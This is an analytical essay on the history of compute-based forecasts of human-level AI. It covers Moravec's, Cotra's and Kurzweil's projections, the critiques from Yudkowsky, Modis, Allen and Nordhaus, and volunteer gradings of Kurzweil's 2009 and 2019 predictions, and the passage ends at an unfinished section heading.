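Moravec thought chess supported his figure. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, its specialized chips did as much chess work as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody has measured that fraction, and if the brain were a hundred times as powerful as Moravec thought, one could just as easily suppose that Kasparov used a three-thousandth of it.

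### Moravec's dates and the computers that existed

Moravec believed that the fastest supercomputers would match the brain by about 2008, but that nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one human. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. He therefore needed to project price-performance, or how much computation a fixed sum buys.

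The best-known trend of this kind is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed the interval to two years. Moravec's curve went back to the mechanical calculators of 1900. The computing power that $1,000 could buy grew a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940 and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, so the doubling time fell from about four years to two. Moravec put it at 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. Kurzweil's growth curves use similar data.

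Engineers had often warned that this progress was about to end. Moravec recalled that in the mid-1970s many thought chip features of three micrometres were close to the limit, and that the warnings returned in 1996, when features were approaching 0.1 micrometres. He was right to expect chips to keep improving, but the new quantum components he thought would take over did not arrive.

Moravec described how his expectations had changed since the 1970s. The table adds the prices and dates from *Mind Children* and compares each forecast with real computers.

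| Forecast made | Operations a second for a brain | Machine and date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips in about ten years, given a project on the scale of Apollo | Nobody started the project, so the forecast lapsed |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer in about 20 years, given as much effort as weapons laboratories make | An American weapons laboratory had such a machine by 1997, though not for AI |
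| 1988 | 10 trillion | A $10 million supercomputer before 2010 | Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million in 2004 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer by 2030 | Computers with cheap graphics cards reached this by the early 2020s |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer in the 2020s | A $2,000 graphics card did roughly this much arithmetic in 2025 |

In 2025, $2,000 was worth about $1,000 in 1998 dollars, so Moravec's last hardware forecast was very nearly right. But the buyer still had to pay for the rest of the computer, and a graphics card reaches its top speed only on work that it can split into many identical calculations, though neural networks are well suited to this.

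These forecasts are about hardware, and it would be unfair to treat them as dates for human-level machine intelligence. Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, used the same figure of 100 trillion instructions a second but expected machines to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. That forecast can't be judged yet. David Waltz's 1988 forecast, which Muehlhauser groups with Moravec's, used much the same method.

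### How far a wrong estimate moves the date

Because computing power grows by doubling, a huge error in the brain estimate moves the forecast date by relatively few years. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, since 2^10 is 1,024. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, underestimating the brain's computation by a factor of a thousand delays the date by 15 years.

| Brain estimate too low by a factor of | Doublings needed | Delay if power doubles every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
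|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 3 years | 5 years | 7 years |
| 100 | 6.6 | 7 years | 10 years | 13 years |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 13 years | 20 years | 27 years |

Supporters of the method can reasonably call its tolerance for errors in the brain estimate a strength. Moravec's estimate rose a hundredfold between 1974 and 1998, which moves the forecast by only 7 to 13 years if computer power doubles every one to two years. But the calculation works only while the doubling continues. If it stopped, a thousandfold underestimate could delay human-level machines indefinitely.

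The date also depends heavily on the doubling time. Moravec wrote that individual AI programs had about 500 MIPS available in 1998. Reaching 100 million MIPS requires a 200,000-fold increase, or 17.6 doublings, which would take until about 2016 if computer power doubles every 12 months, 2024 if every 18 months, and 2033 if every 24 months. The graphics card of 2025 fits the 18-month rate, so the 12-month doubling that Moravec saw in the late 1990s did not last.

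The assumed budget matters almost as much. A buyer with $10 million gets 10,000 times as much computing power as one with $1,000, equal to about 20 years of improvement at the middle rate.

### Hardware without a program

In 2004, $6 million could buy as much computing power as a brain needs, by Moravec's 1988 estimate, but nobody knew what program to run on it. The main objection to the method is that a computer as powerful as the brain is no more intelligent than a pocket calculator until someone gives it the right software, and trends in computer prices can't show when that will happen.

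John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser at Stanford, still held the Dartmouth view that existing computers were powerful enough. Moravec concluded the opposite in the early 1970s, when he found the laboratory's computer hopelessly slow even for simple vision. He later argued that a shortage of computing power explained much of AI's disappointing history. Computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers bought smaller and cheaper ones as their budgets shrank, and a typical program had about 1 MIPS throughout. Progress picked up in the 1990s, when the computing power available to a typical program began to double every year. The main public exception was chess, where computer companies lent large machines and programs improved steadily the whole time.

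Chess is good evidence for Moravec's view, since a program that searches further plays better. But it doesn't show that more powerful computers would have made the other programs of the 1960s succeed. Those programs also lacked everyday knowledge, and their searches grew too fast for better hardware to help much.

The economist Robin Hanson raised a different difficulty in a commentary on Moravec's article (Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, 1998). If the power of the typical researcher's computer sets the pace of progress, he asked, why not fire most of the researchers and give the rest supercomputers? He meant this as a challenge to the argument, but AI companies later did something like his second suggestion when they concentrated enormous computing power on a few projects.

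The period since 2012 supports Moravec much more strongly. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained a neural network on two video-game graphics cards, and it won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Similar networks had existed since the 1980s, but earlier computers were too slow to train such a large one on so many pictures. In 2018 OpenAI calculated that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012. Language models followed, and they also generally improved as developers trained larger ones on more text.

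So software did follow hardware, at least in the sense that a familiar approach began to work once computers were powerful enough. But the price trend Moravec had projected accounts for only a minor part of the increase, since doubling every two years multiplies computing power just eightfold in six years. The rest came mainly from companies buying far more chips and running them together for longer. Moravec had thought nobody would spend tens of millions of dollars on one artificial mind, though he pointed out in the same article that a factory could train a program once on a large computer and copy it into any number of robots. The spending turned out to be worthwhile because a company can likewise sell the use of one trained model to millions of people.

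Researchers also improved their methods, for example with the transformer, the 2017 network design behind modern language models. The record after 2012 therefore shows that computing power was necessary and that more of it helped a great deal, but not that machines reach the human level when their hardware matches the brain.

### Cotra's estimate of training

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used the comparison with the brain to estimate the computer power needed to train an AI system, instead of the power needed to run one. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, was about "transformative AI". She defined this as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which a machine could do without matching people at everything.

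Cotra relied on a colleague's estimate that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, ten times Moravec's figure, with a plausible range from 10^13 to 10^17. A person has lived about a billion seconds by age 32, so a human upbringing takes about 10^24 operations, her lowest starting point. Her highest was the total for all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, about 10^41. For those in between, she imagined a neural network that did about as much computing as a brain, and extrapolated from smaller networks to estimate how much training it would need.

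She then gave each starting point a weight and allowed for cheaper computing, more efficient training methods and bigger budgets. This gave a probability for each year, which reached 50% in about 2050.

This improves on Moravec's method by counting the computation needed to produce the program, which he had left out of his dates, and by reporting how uncertain the answer is. The uncertainty is very large. The gap between 10^24 and 10^41 is about 56 doublings, and Cotra expected the computation a dollar buys to double about every two and a half years. At that rate alone, moving from the lowest starting point to the highest would take 141 years. The 50% date therefore depends heavily on the weights, which were a matter of judgment.

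### Yudkowsky's criticism and the later revisions

In December 2021 Yudkowsky attacked these forecasts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost useless for estimating the amount the other needs. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when a computer's power consumption falls to 20 watts. He also argued that the computation needed depends on how well the designers understand what they are doing. It might be vastly more than the brain uses if their methods are poor, or much less if their methods are excellent, so there is no fixed amount of hardware whose arrival a forecaster can predict.

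The second argument is stronger. Cotra allowed for better methods, but as a steady trend, whereas one new idea could suddenly change how much computation is needed. The comparison with watts is less fair, because computation is connected to ability in a way that power consumption is not. Developers have repeatedly found that a model trained with more computation performs better, and they can often predict roughly by how much.

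Yudkowsky was also unfair to Moravec. In an imaginary conversation, he has Moravec predict in *Mind Children* that strong AI will arrive in about 2010. The book gave that date for a $10 million supercomputer with the brain's processing power, and Virginia Tech's cheaper machine reached that power six years earlier. Yudkowsky still expected AGI sooner than Cotra's 50% date.

In August 2022, Cotra also brought her 50% date for transformative AI forward, to about 2040, and gave a 15% chance of it arriving by 2030. One reason was that she now thought AI able to automate much of AI research might be enough, a lower requirement than she had used before. In a published discussion in November 2023, she gave a median estimate of 13 years, or about 2036, for machines able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. This estimate is for a different target, so it isn't a direct update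 of her earlier forecasts.

By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, twenty times Cotra's figure for a human upbringing. GPT-4 was still far below human level on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. Matching the computation in a human upbringing was therefore not enough to reach human level with the methods of 2023, as Cotra had expected when she gave that starting point a weight of only 5%. It is too early to judge her dates of 2050 and 2040 for transformative AI.

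## Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns

Moravec and Cotra projected the price of computing but gave little reason for it to keep falling. Ray Kurzweil offered a reason, which implied that the price would fall faster and faster. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he presented cheaper computing as one case of a law that covers all evolution. He developed the argument in his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*.

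### Three claims in one law

Kurzweil's broadest claim is that evolution speeds up because each stage produces better methods, which the next stage uses. He applies this to living things as well as tools. The first cells took billions of years to evolve and *Homo sapiens* only hundreds of thousands, and by 2001 he thought that fundamental changes in technology took just a few years. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. The total is right if each whole decade is counted at the rate reached by its end, which gives 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second and 10,240 in the tenth. But nobody can check the figure, because progress has no unit of measurement.

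His claim about information technology is narrower and much easier to test. He holds that the amount of computing, memory or DNA sequencing a dollar buys grows exponentially. Any one method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. As the method nears its limit, researchers look harder for a replacement, which starts a new S-curve before growth has stopped.

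The third claim is that machines will therefore reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and bring about the singularity by 2045. This doesn't follow from the second claim, as Kurzweil partly admits when he calls enough hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". The second claim doesn't depend on the first either, because computers could get steadily cheaper even if biological evolution didn't tend to speed up.

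### How computing and knowledge feed each other

Kurzweil gives the clearest version of his model in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to the book. It uses these quantities:

- V is the power of computing: how many calculations a second a fixed sum buys.
- W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers.
- N is the amount of resources that people devote to computing.
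- t is time, and c₁, c₂, c₃ and c₄ are constants.

Kurzweil assumes that computing power (V) is proportional to knowledge (W), so V = c₁W, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, so dW/dt = c₂V. His example of this feedback in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) is that engineers designed the first computers on paper but now use computers to work out many details of the next generation.

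Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth with a fixed doubling time.

To get acceleration, Kurzweil adds investment. As computers become more useful, people spend more on them, so N = c₃e^(c₄t), where e is about 2.718. Knowledge now grows in proportion to both spending and power, so dW/dt = c₂NV. If W₀ is the knowledge at the start, the solution is:

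W = W₀ × exp[(c₁c₂c₃ ÷ c₄) × (e^(c₄t) − 1)]

Here "exp" means e raised to the power in brackets. That power itself grows exponentially, so the result is a double exponential, and the doubling time keeps shrinking. (The formula in the 2001 essay has only t² in the exponent, which speeds up less.)

Suppose that knowledge, power and spending all start at 1, that knowledge at first grows by 20% a year, and that spending grows by 5% a year, with both rates continuously compounded.

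| Year | Spending | Power if spending stays at 1 | Power if spending grows | Doubling time if spending grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 years |
| 10 | 1.6 | 7.4 | 13 | 2.1 years |
| 20 | 2.7 | 55 | 966 | 1.3 years |
| 30 | 4.5 | 403 | 1.1 million | 9 months |
| 40 | 7.4 | 2,981 | 126 billion | 6 months |

Spending rises only about sevenfold in 40 years, but power ends up 42 million times higher than it would have been without the increase. Even so, power never becomes infinite. Kurzweil considered growth laws like the squared law that von Foerster's group applied to population, but rejected them because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy.

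The model's weakest assumption is that a given amount of computing adds the same amount of knowledge however much people already know. If returns diminish, as in the objection to Good's explosion, knowledge might grow only in proportion to the square root of computing power. Growth would then be slower than exponential under steady spending, and eventually only exponential under exponentially growing spending. Kurzweil thought his assumption was conservative because separate inventions multiply each other's effects. Inventions can combine this way, but that doesn't show that people will keep finding them at the same rate.

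### Forty-nine machines and fifteen lists

As evidence, Kurzweil plotted 49 well-known calculators and computers from the twentieth century by the number of instructions per second that $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation. The machines used five kinds of hardware in turn: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, the only kind that Moore's law describes. The number of instructions per second that $1,000 bought doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

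He fitted this formula to the data, where S is calculations per second for $1,000:

S = 10^[6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11]

In 1900 the power of ten is 6 − 11, or −5, so $1,000 bought about one calculation every 28 hours. In 2000 it is 20.4 − 11, or 9.4, so $1,000 bought 2.5 billion calculations a second. On this curve the doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000 and 11 months in 2025.

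The chart is strong evidence that progress continued through several changes of hardware, but much weaker evidence for a double exponential. A slow trend before electronics and a faster one afterwards would produce a similar upward bend without implying any further acceleration. The Yale economist William Nordhaus compiled his own long series and found a major break in the trend around the Second World War.

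In the 2005 book, Kurzweil supported the broader claim about evolution with fifteen lists of milestones in the history of life and technology. For each milestone, he plotted how long ago it happened against the time until the next one. With both scales logarithmic, the points fall roughly along a straight line, and the gaps between milestones shrink towards the present.

But the way people compile such lists can produce this line by itself. People know recent history in more detail, so a historian might choose events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps of 9,000, 900 and 90 years make a perfectly straight line. A historian who did the same in 1900 would have found the same acceleration, leading up to 1900. The writer Kevin Kelly made much the same objection in his essay "The Singularity Is Always Near".

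### From the curve to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil based his date for human-level machine intelligence on an estimate of the brain's computing capacity. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. By 2005 he thought that 10^16 would be enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does, and that simulating every neuron in detail would take about 10^19. He projected that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations a second in 2023, and 10^19 only eight years later.

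Kurzweil allotted the remaining six years, from 2023 to 2029, to software. He expected researchers to scan brains in ever finer detail, work out each region's methods, and program computers to use them. As in Moravec's method, no price trend covers this step. Kurzweil said the most practical way to capture the detail was to scan the brain from inside with robots the size of blood cells, but he expected such robots to be viable only by 2030, so his schedule left little room for delay.

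According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil predicted in the book that a machine would be able to pass a Turing test in 2029. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes a much stronger version of the claim, that an AI will "do everything that any human being can do".

Kurzweil's date for the singularity comes from a different calculation, which AI Impacts reconstructs. In this calculation, $1,000 buys 10^17 calculations a second in the early 2030s. If the world spends $1 trillion a year on computing, the machines bought that year can do 10^26 calculations a second, Kurzweil's figure for ten billion human brains. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10^26 calculations a second, and the machines bought in one year have a billion times the capacity of all those brains. He chose 2045 as the year when this increase in capacity would transform human life.

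The curve gives no reason to choose a billion as the threshold. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), a reply to Kelly, Kurzweil explained that he was thinking of the edge of a black hole, past which it is difficult to see, and not of a point of infinity. The singularity is then a matter of degree, and its date depends heavily on the degree chosen. The table applies the appendix's curve to spending of $1 trillion a year.

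| One year's new machines, compared with all human brains | Year |
|---|---|
| Equal | 2026 |
| 1,000 times the capacity | 2034 |
| 1 million times | 2042 |
| 1 billion times | 2049 |

The appendix reaches the first threshold several years earlier than the main argument does, and the last one about four years later. Both calculations treat a billion times the computation as a billion times the intelligence, but running a billion copies of a bad chess program takes a billion times the computation of one copy and doesn't produce a better player.

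### Modis: growth that levels off

Kurzweil got thirteen of his fifteen lists of milestones from the physicist Theodore Modis, who had collected them for his own study and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to the milestones. He preferred the S-curve, which implied that the rate of change had already reached its maximum.

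His method treats all the milestones as equally important. He defines importance as the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one, so the sooner the next milestone comes, the more complexity the earlier one must have added. The data alone can't settle which curve is right. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes that the same data points could be the first half of an S-curve or a sequence that ends in a singularity.

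The choice of milestones also makes a large difference. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) uses 14, from the domestication of fire to AI, which it dates to 2023. The last three gaps between milestones are 46, 46 and 28 years. If Modis had dated the Internet milestone to 1985 instead of 1995, they would have been 46, 36 and 38 years, and the slowdown would look more definite. He tried to reduce this subjectivity by checking his choices against those of Nobel laureates and other authorities, but experts can share a bias towards recent events.

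The two curves' forecasts are a better test. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2020) reported that none of the major milestones the exponential had predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had appeared. His S-curve put the next milestone at about 2033, possibly a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and other fields. If AI became a milestone in 2023, as he now holds, it arrived ten years before the S-curve's date and five years after the last of the exponential's three dates. Neither curve did well, though the comparison is inexact because the lists behind the two papers differ. His latest fit puts the next cluster at around 2050.

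In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) makes a second argument that doesn't depend on milestones. He holds that every exponential in nature turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, on which growth depends on both how much has already occurred and how much remains before the ceiling. When the S-curve reaches 10% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 11% higher. At 13% of the ceiling the gap is 15%, which he thinks most people would notice, and at the halfway point the exponential is twice as high. A trend that is just about to bend visibly therefore has a ceiling only about seven times its present level. Based on the histories of American oil production, transistors and world population, he allows for a ceiling up to 14 times the present level.

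Kurzweil accepts that growth has physical limits but doesn't expect it to reach them this century. The factor of seven applies only if the trend is about to slow. At a thousandth of its ceiling, a trend differs from an exponential by 0.1%, so nobody could tell that it would still grow a thousandfold. Modis replies that a process below 10% of its final size can't seriously affect society, but he is generalising from a few cases.

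His own estimates of ceilings show how risky this is. He expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to rise less than eightfold. The Intel chip he marked as the next data point had about 3 billion transistors, and a processor in laptops Apple sold in 2023 had 92 billion. He also thought Internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, but well over 90% of Americans are now online.

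Modis is more persuasive about what happens when one technology replaces another. Kurzweil treats a chain of S-curves as a smooth exponential. Modis (2011), in *there will be no singularity extended*, argues that growth in such a chain slows between one curve and the next. If he is right, a forecaster can't assume that the replacement will arrive soon enough to keep the doubling time constant, let alone shorten it.

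### Allen and the complexity brake

In October 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued that the singularity was not near. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints passages from their article and from Kurzweil's reply. Allen and Greaves wrote that laws like Kurzweil's "will work until they don't", and that running today's software faster would not make it intelligent. They argued that better software would require a scientific understanding of human thought, which researchers had barely begun to acquire.

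They expected a "complexity brake" to slow that work, because the more scientists learn about the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* identifies three routes to the software in their argument: understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought each was unlikely by 2045, because neither brain science nor AI research showed exponential progress.

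Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read the 2005 book. He answered the point about laws by arguing that inventions are like molecules in a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but the gas as a whole is highly predictable. The analogy is weak because gas laws rely on enormous numbers of molecules whose behaviour never changes, whereas only a few companies make advanced chips, and they all depend on many of the same suppliers and ideas.

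His answer about complexity is better. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, but the genome that guides its construction contains under a billion bytes. Kurzweil argued that removing the genome's repetitions reduces the design to tens of millions of bytes. The brain must therefore repeat a much smaller number of patterns, so researchers don't have to understand every circuit separately. This refutes the idea that every circuit has its own design. But a short description can still be very hard to discover, and the genome can build a brain only with the help of cells that already have the machinery to read it.

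Developers of language models took the third of Allen's routes. They built the models without a detailed theory of human thought, and by 2026 the models could do many things that he had thought would require one. This counts heavily against his claim about software. It supports Kurzweil only modestly, because he expected the methods to come mainly from studying the brain. AI Impacts notes that the original argument lacks a measure of progress, so showing that research is slow and has far to go doesn't show that it will miss a particular date. The complexity brake may still describe brain science, where researchers remain far from a working model of a human brain.

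### Nordhaus and the economy

In 2015 Nordhaus searched economic statistics for signs of an approaching singularity, in which rapid improvement in computing would make the whole economy grow much faster. Whether this happens depends mainly on how easily computing can replace other inputs, such as labour and buildings.

Suppose a firm spends $10 of every $100 on computing, and the price of computing falls by 90%. If the firm can't replace anything else with computers, its costs fall from $100 to $91. Even free computing would save only another dollar. But if it can replace staff and offices with computers, it will spend a growing share of its budget on computing, and each further price cut will save it more. If this happened across the economy, growth could accelerate without any obvious limit.

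If the economy were approaching a singularity, productivity should grow faster each decade, and a rising share of income should go to the owners of capital, especially computers and software. Nordhaus found that productivity growth in the United States was not speeding up. Some other measures were moving in the predicted direction, but far too slowly for a singularity by 2045, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

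Kurzweil answers economists that official statistics miss most of the improvement in information technology, because a computer that costs the same but does a thousand times as much may count for little more in them. That could explain some of the weak productivity growth, but not the slow change in shares of income, which statisticians measure in money and which should rise if computers are replacing everything else. A better reply is that acceleration can look ordinary until late, as in Solomonoff's model, so tests on data from before 2015 might give little warning. Those tests are good evidence that no explosion was under way then, but they can't rule one out for the 2040s.

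### What $1,000 bought in 2025

By 2025, enough time had passed to test the measurable part of the law. Kurzweil's curve gives about 5 × 10^16 calculations a second for $1,000 in that year. Nvidia's RTX 5090, the $2,000 graphics card that nearly met Moravec's projection, is a fair comparison after adjusting for inflation. It does about 10^14 operations a second on ordinary 32-bit numbers.

Nvidia also advertised 3,352 trillion operations, or about 3.4 × 10^15. This figure counts operations on much less precise 4-bit numbers and assumes the chip can skip half the calculations because they involve zeros. Neural networks can often work with such imprecise numbers, and Kurzweil had said that his figures from 2000 onwards assumed the kind of calculations neural networks use, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones.

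| Projection or machine | Calculations a second for about $1,000, in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil's curve | 5 × 10^16 |
| The curve's doubling time in 2000, with no further acceleration | 4 × 10^15 |
| The graphics card, as advertised for AI | 3.4 × 10^15 |
| The graphics card, with 32-bit numbers | 10^14 |

The card therefore falls short of the curve by a factor of 15 on the generous count and 500 on the strict one. Because the curve was rising steeply, these shortfalls equal delays of only about three and a half years and eight years. On the generous count, price-performance kept doubling at roughly the same rate as in 2000. But its growth did not accelerate on either count, so the prediction of a double exponential failed.

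Around 2005, manufacturers found that they could no longer make processors much faster each year without overheating them. Progress shifted to specialised chips such as graphics cards, which continued to improve because they do many calculations at once. Kurzweil had expected three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to replace flat chips in the 2010s. Manufacturers now stack some memory chips, but processors are still largely flat and made of silicon.

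The switch to graphics cards brought a partly one-off gain, which hides how much the underlying trend slowed. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI examined 470 graphics cards released between 2006 and 2021 and found that operations per second per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil said that computing per dollar had grown a billionfold since his student days and would do so again within 25 years. His forecast requires a doubling every ten months, or almost 600,000-fold growth from 2009 to 2025. At the rate Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found, growth over that period would have been about 84-fold.

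Averages over longer periods support Kurzweil more. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* reports a 20-quadrillion-fold gain in 80 years, or a doubling about every 18 months. But an 80-year average is weak evidence about the last 15 years. *Halfway to the Singularity* observes that few of the trends Kurzweil relies on keep the same pace for twenty years, so his forecasts become less accurate the further ahead he looks.

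If price-performance doubles every two and a half years from now on, $1,000 will buy Kurzweil's 10^16 calculations a second in about 2042, counting calculations with 32-bit numbers. That is almost two decades later than he projected. The date moves up to about 2029 if calculations are counted using the advertised AI figure instead.

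## How Kurzweil's predictions have been graded

Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, makes hundreds of short predictions about life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, on subjects from schools to warfare. Kurzweil judged that 86% of the predictions for 2009 came true or very nearly did. Two groups of volunteers graded the 2009 chapter and put the share at 43% and 30%.

### Kurzweil's own marks

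Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 predictions for 2009 and gave each one a grade and a short defence.

| Grade | Predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 115 | 78% |
| Essentially correct | 12 | 8% |
| Partially correct | 17 | 12% |
| Wrong | 3 | 2% |

The 86% figure combines the top two rows, which total 127 predictions. Kurzweil used "essentially correct" mainly for predictions that had missed their date but that he expected to come true within a year or two. He argued that he had made the book's predictions by decade, so a short delay hardly mattered, and that his critics had expected him to be wrong by decades or centuries.

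IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* gives an earlier count by Kurzweil, who found 108 predictions in the book and graded 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, a success rate of 94%. His other, lower figure spread more widely. Luu (2022), in *futurist predictions*, notes that people often repeat it, among them Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil.

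Several of the grades depend on products from Kurzweil's own companies. He had predicted cheap, palm-sized machines that would read print aloud to blind people, and marked this correct because one of his companies had started selling such a machine in 2008. The prediction was right, but because his own company fulfilled it, it is weaker evidence that he can foresee what other people will do, which is what a forecast of human-level machine intelligence mostly requires.

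### What the volunteers found

Stuart Armstrong, who later co-wrote the study of five famous AI predictions, wanted grades from people other than Kurzweil. He explained his method in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* (Armstrong, 2013). He divided the 2009 chapter into 172 statements and asked for volunteers to grade them. Eighteen people volunteered, and nine of them submitted grades. Each received the statements in a different random order and went as far down the list as they liked, so even those who stopped early had graded a fair sample. One graded all 172, another only ten, and the average was 59.

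Armstrong told volunteers to count a prediction as true if it had come true in the United States by the end of 2011, two years after Kurzweil's deadline. They had to judge the wording strictly, asking what a reader in 1999 would have understood and whether that reader could have profited from believing the prediction. They gave ambiguous statements no benefit of the doubt, but did not mark predictions down for being easy.

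In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019, which he divided into 105 statements. Of the 34 volunteers who took part, 24 graded the whole list. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the shares in each category.

| Judgment | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 (27%) | 12% |
| Weakly true | 82 (15%) | 12% |
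| Cannot decide | 58 (11%) | 10% |
| Weakly false | 73 (14%) | 15% |
| False | 172 (32%) | 52% |
| All judgments | 531 | 3,078 |

Nine volunteers made 531 judgments of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, and 228 of these (43%) rated the prediction true or weakly true. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) gives 42%. Armstrong did not report how closely the volunteers agreed, but the result hardly changed when he averaged their individual scores, so the volunteers who made the most judgments had not distorted it. A separate group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, made 204 judgments and was much harsher, rating 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. These figures are less reliable because the group's members chose which predictions to grade.

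The 2019 predictions did much worse, at 24%. The comparison is slightly unfair because Armstrong gave the 2009 predictions two extra years to come true and the 2019 predictions none, but few of the 2019 predictions would have come true with two more years. For example, Kurzweil had expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images so convincing that people could not tell whether a caller was in the room.

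The 2020 volunteers agreed with each other moderately well. On a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), the standard deviation of the grades for each prediction averaged 0.97. It would be 0 if everyone agreed, 1.4 if equal numbers chose each grade, and 2 if half chose "true" and half chose "false". The volunteers were unanimous on only five predictions, all graded false, which concerned virtual reality or lifelike communication at a distance. The prediction they rated most accurate, that a human underclass would still exist, required no new technology.

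In 2020, a reader commenting on Armstrong's results thought that Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were much better on software than on hardware and biology, where he had overestimated how much would change. Live captions and translation apps that worked in ordinary conversation had arrived just in time, and the reader doubted that anyone in 1999 could have predicted them by extending the trends in the speech and translation programs of the time.

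### Four predictions for 2009

Kurzweil predicted that "telephone" communication would be mainly wireless. By 2009, according to International Telecommunication Union figures he cites, 67% of the world's people used mobile phones and about 18% used fixed lines, so the prediction was met on time. It was also fairly safe, since by his own account mobile users already outnumbered landline users in the United States by 2000, a year after the book came out. A simple percentage of correct predictions gives it the same weight as one that almost nobody else would have made.

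Kurzweil's prediction that people would create most text by speaking instead of typing failed. He made it twice, in his passages on computers and on education, and graded it differently each time, though he admitted in both places that people did not dictate most text. He marked the education version "wrong" and the computer version "partially correct". The computer version also said that keyboards would still be in use and that dictation software would be far more accurate than human transcriptionists. In 2010 he thought people might dictate most text within ten years, but in 2020 most were still typing.

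The supercomputer prediction came true late. Kurzweil expected the fastest machines of 2009 to match the brain's computing capacity, which he then put at 20 petaflops, or 20 million billion calculations a second. The fastest computer at the end of 2009, Jaguar in Tennessee, reached about 1.8 petaflops on the standard test. IBM's Sequoia had a theoretical peak of 20 petaflops when it entered service in 2012, and the Chinese Tianhe-2 passed 20 on the standard test in 2013. Kurzweil called his prediction essentially correct, while a critic he quotes called it "wildly, laughably wrong". Both were partly right, because the fastest computer in 2009 was about 11 times too slow, but supercomputers closed that gap in three or four years.

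Even this numerical prediction is open to argument. No 20-petaflop machine existed by Armstrong's deadline, the end of 2011. But Japan's K computer passed 10 petaflops that November, which matched Kurzweil's lower 2005 estimate of the brain's computing power. A grader who cared mainly about matching the brain could therefore mark the prediction true, even though it missed the stated number.

"Cables are disappearing" is too vague to judge because it gives no proportion. It would be true if a tenth of the cables had gone and also if nearly all of them had, so its graders reached different verdicts without disagreeing about how many cables there were. Kurzweil, who went on to say that pointing devices, microphones, displays, printers and the occasional keyboard would communicate by short-distance wireless, graded the prediction correct because he had not said cables would be gone. Armstrong,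 who tried grading ten random predictions himself before recruiting anyone, marked it weakly true even though his own office was full of cables. A reader who graded the same ten marked it false because wired mice, printers and displays were still more common than wireless ones.

### Why the scores are so far apart

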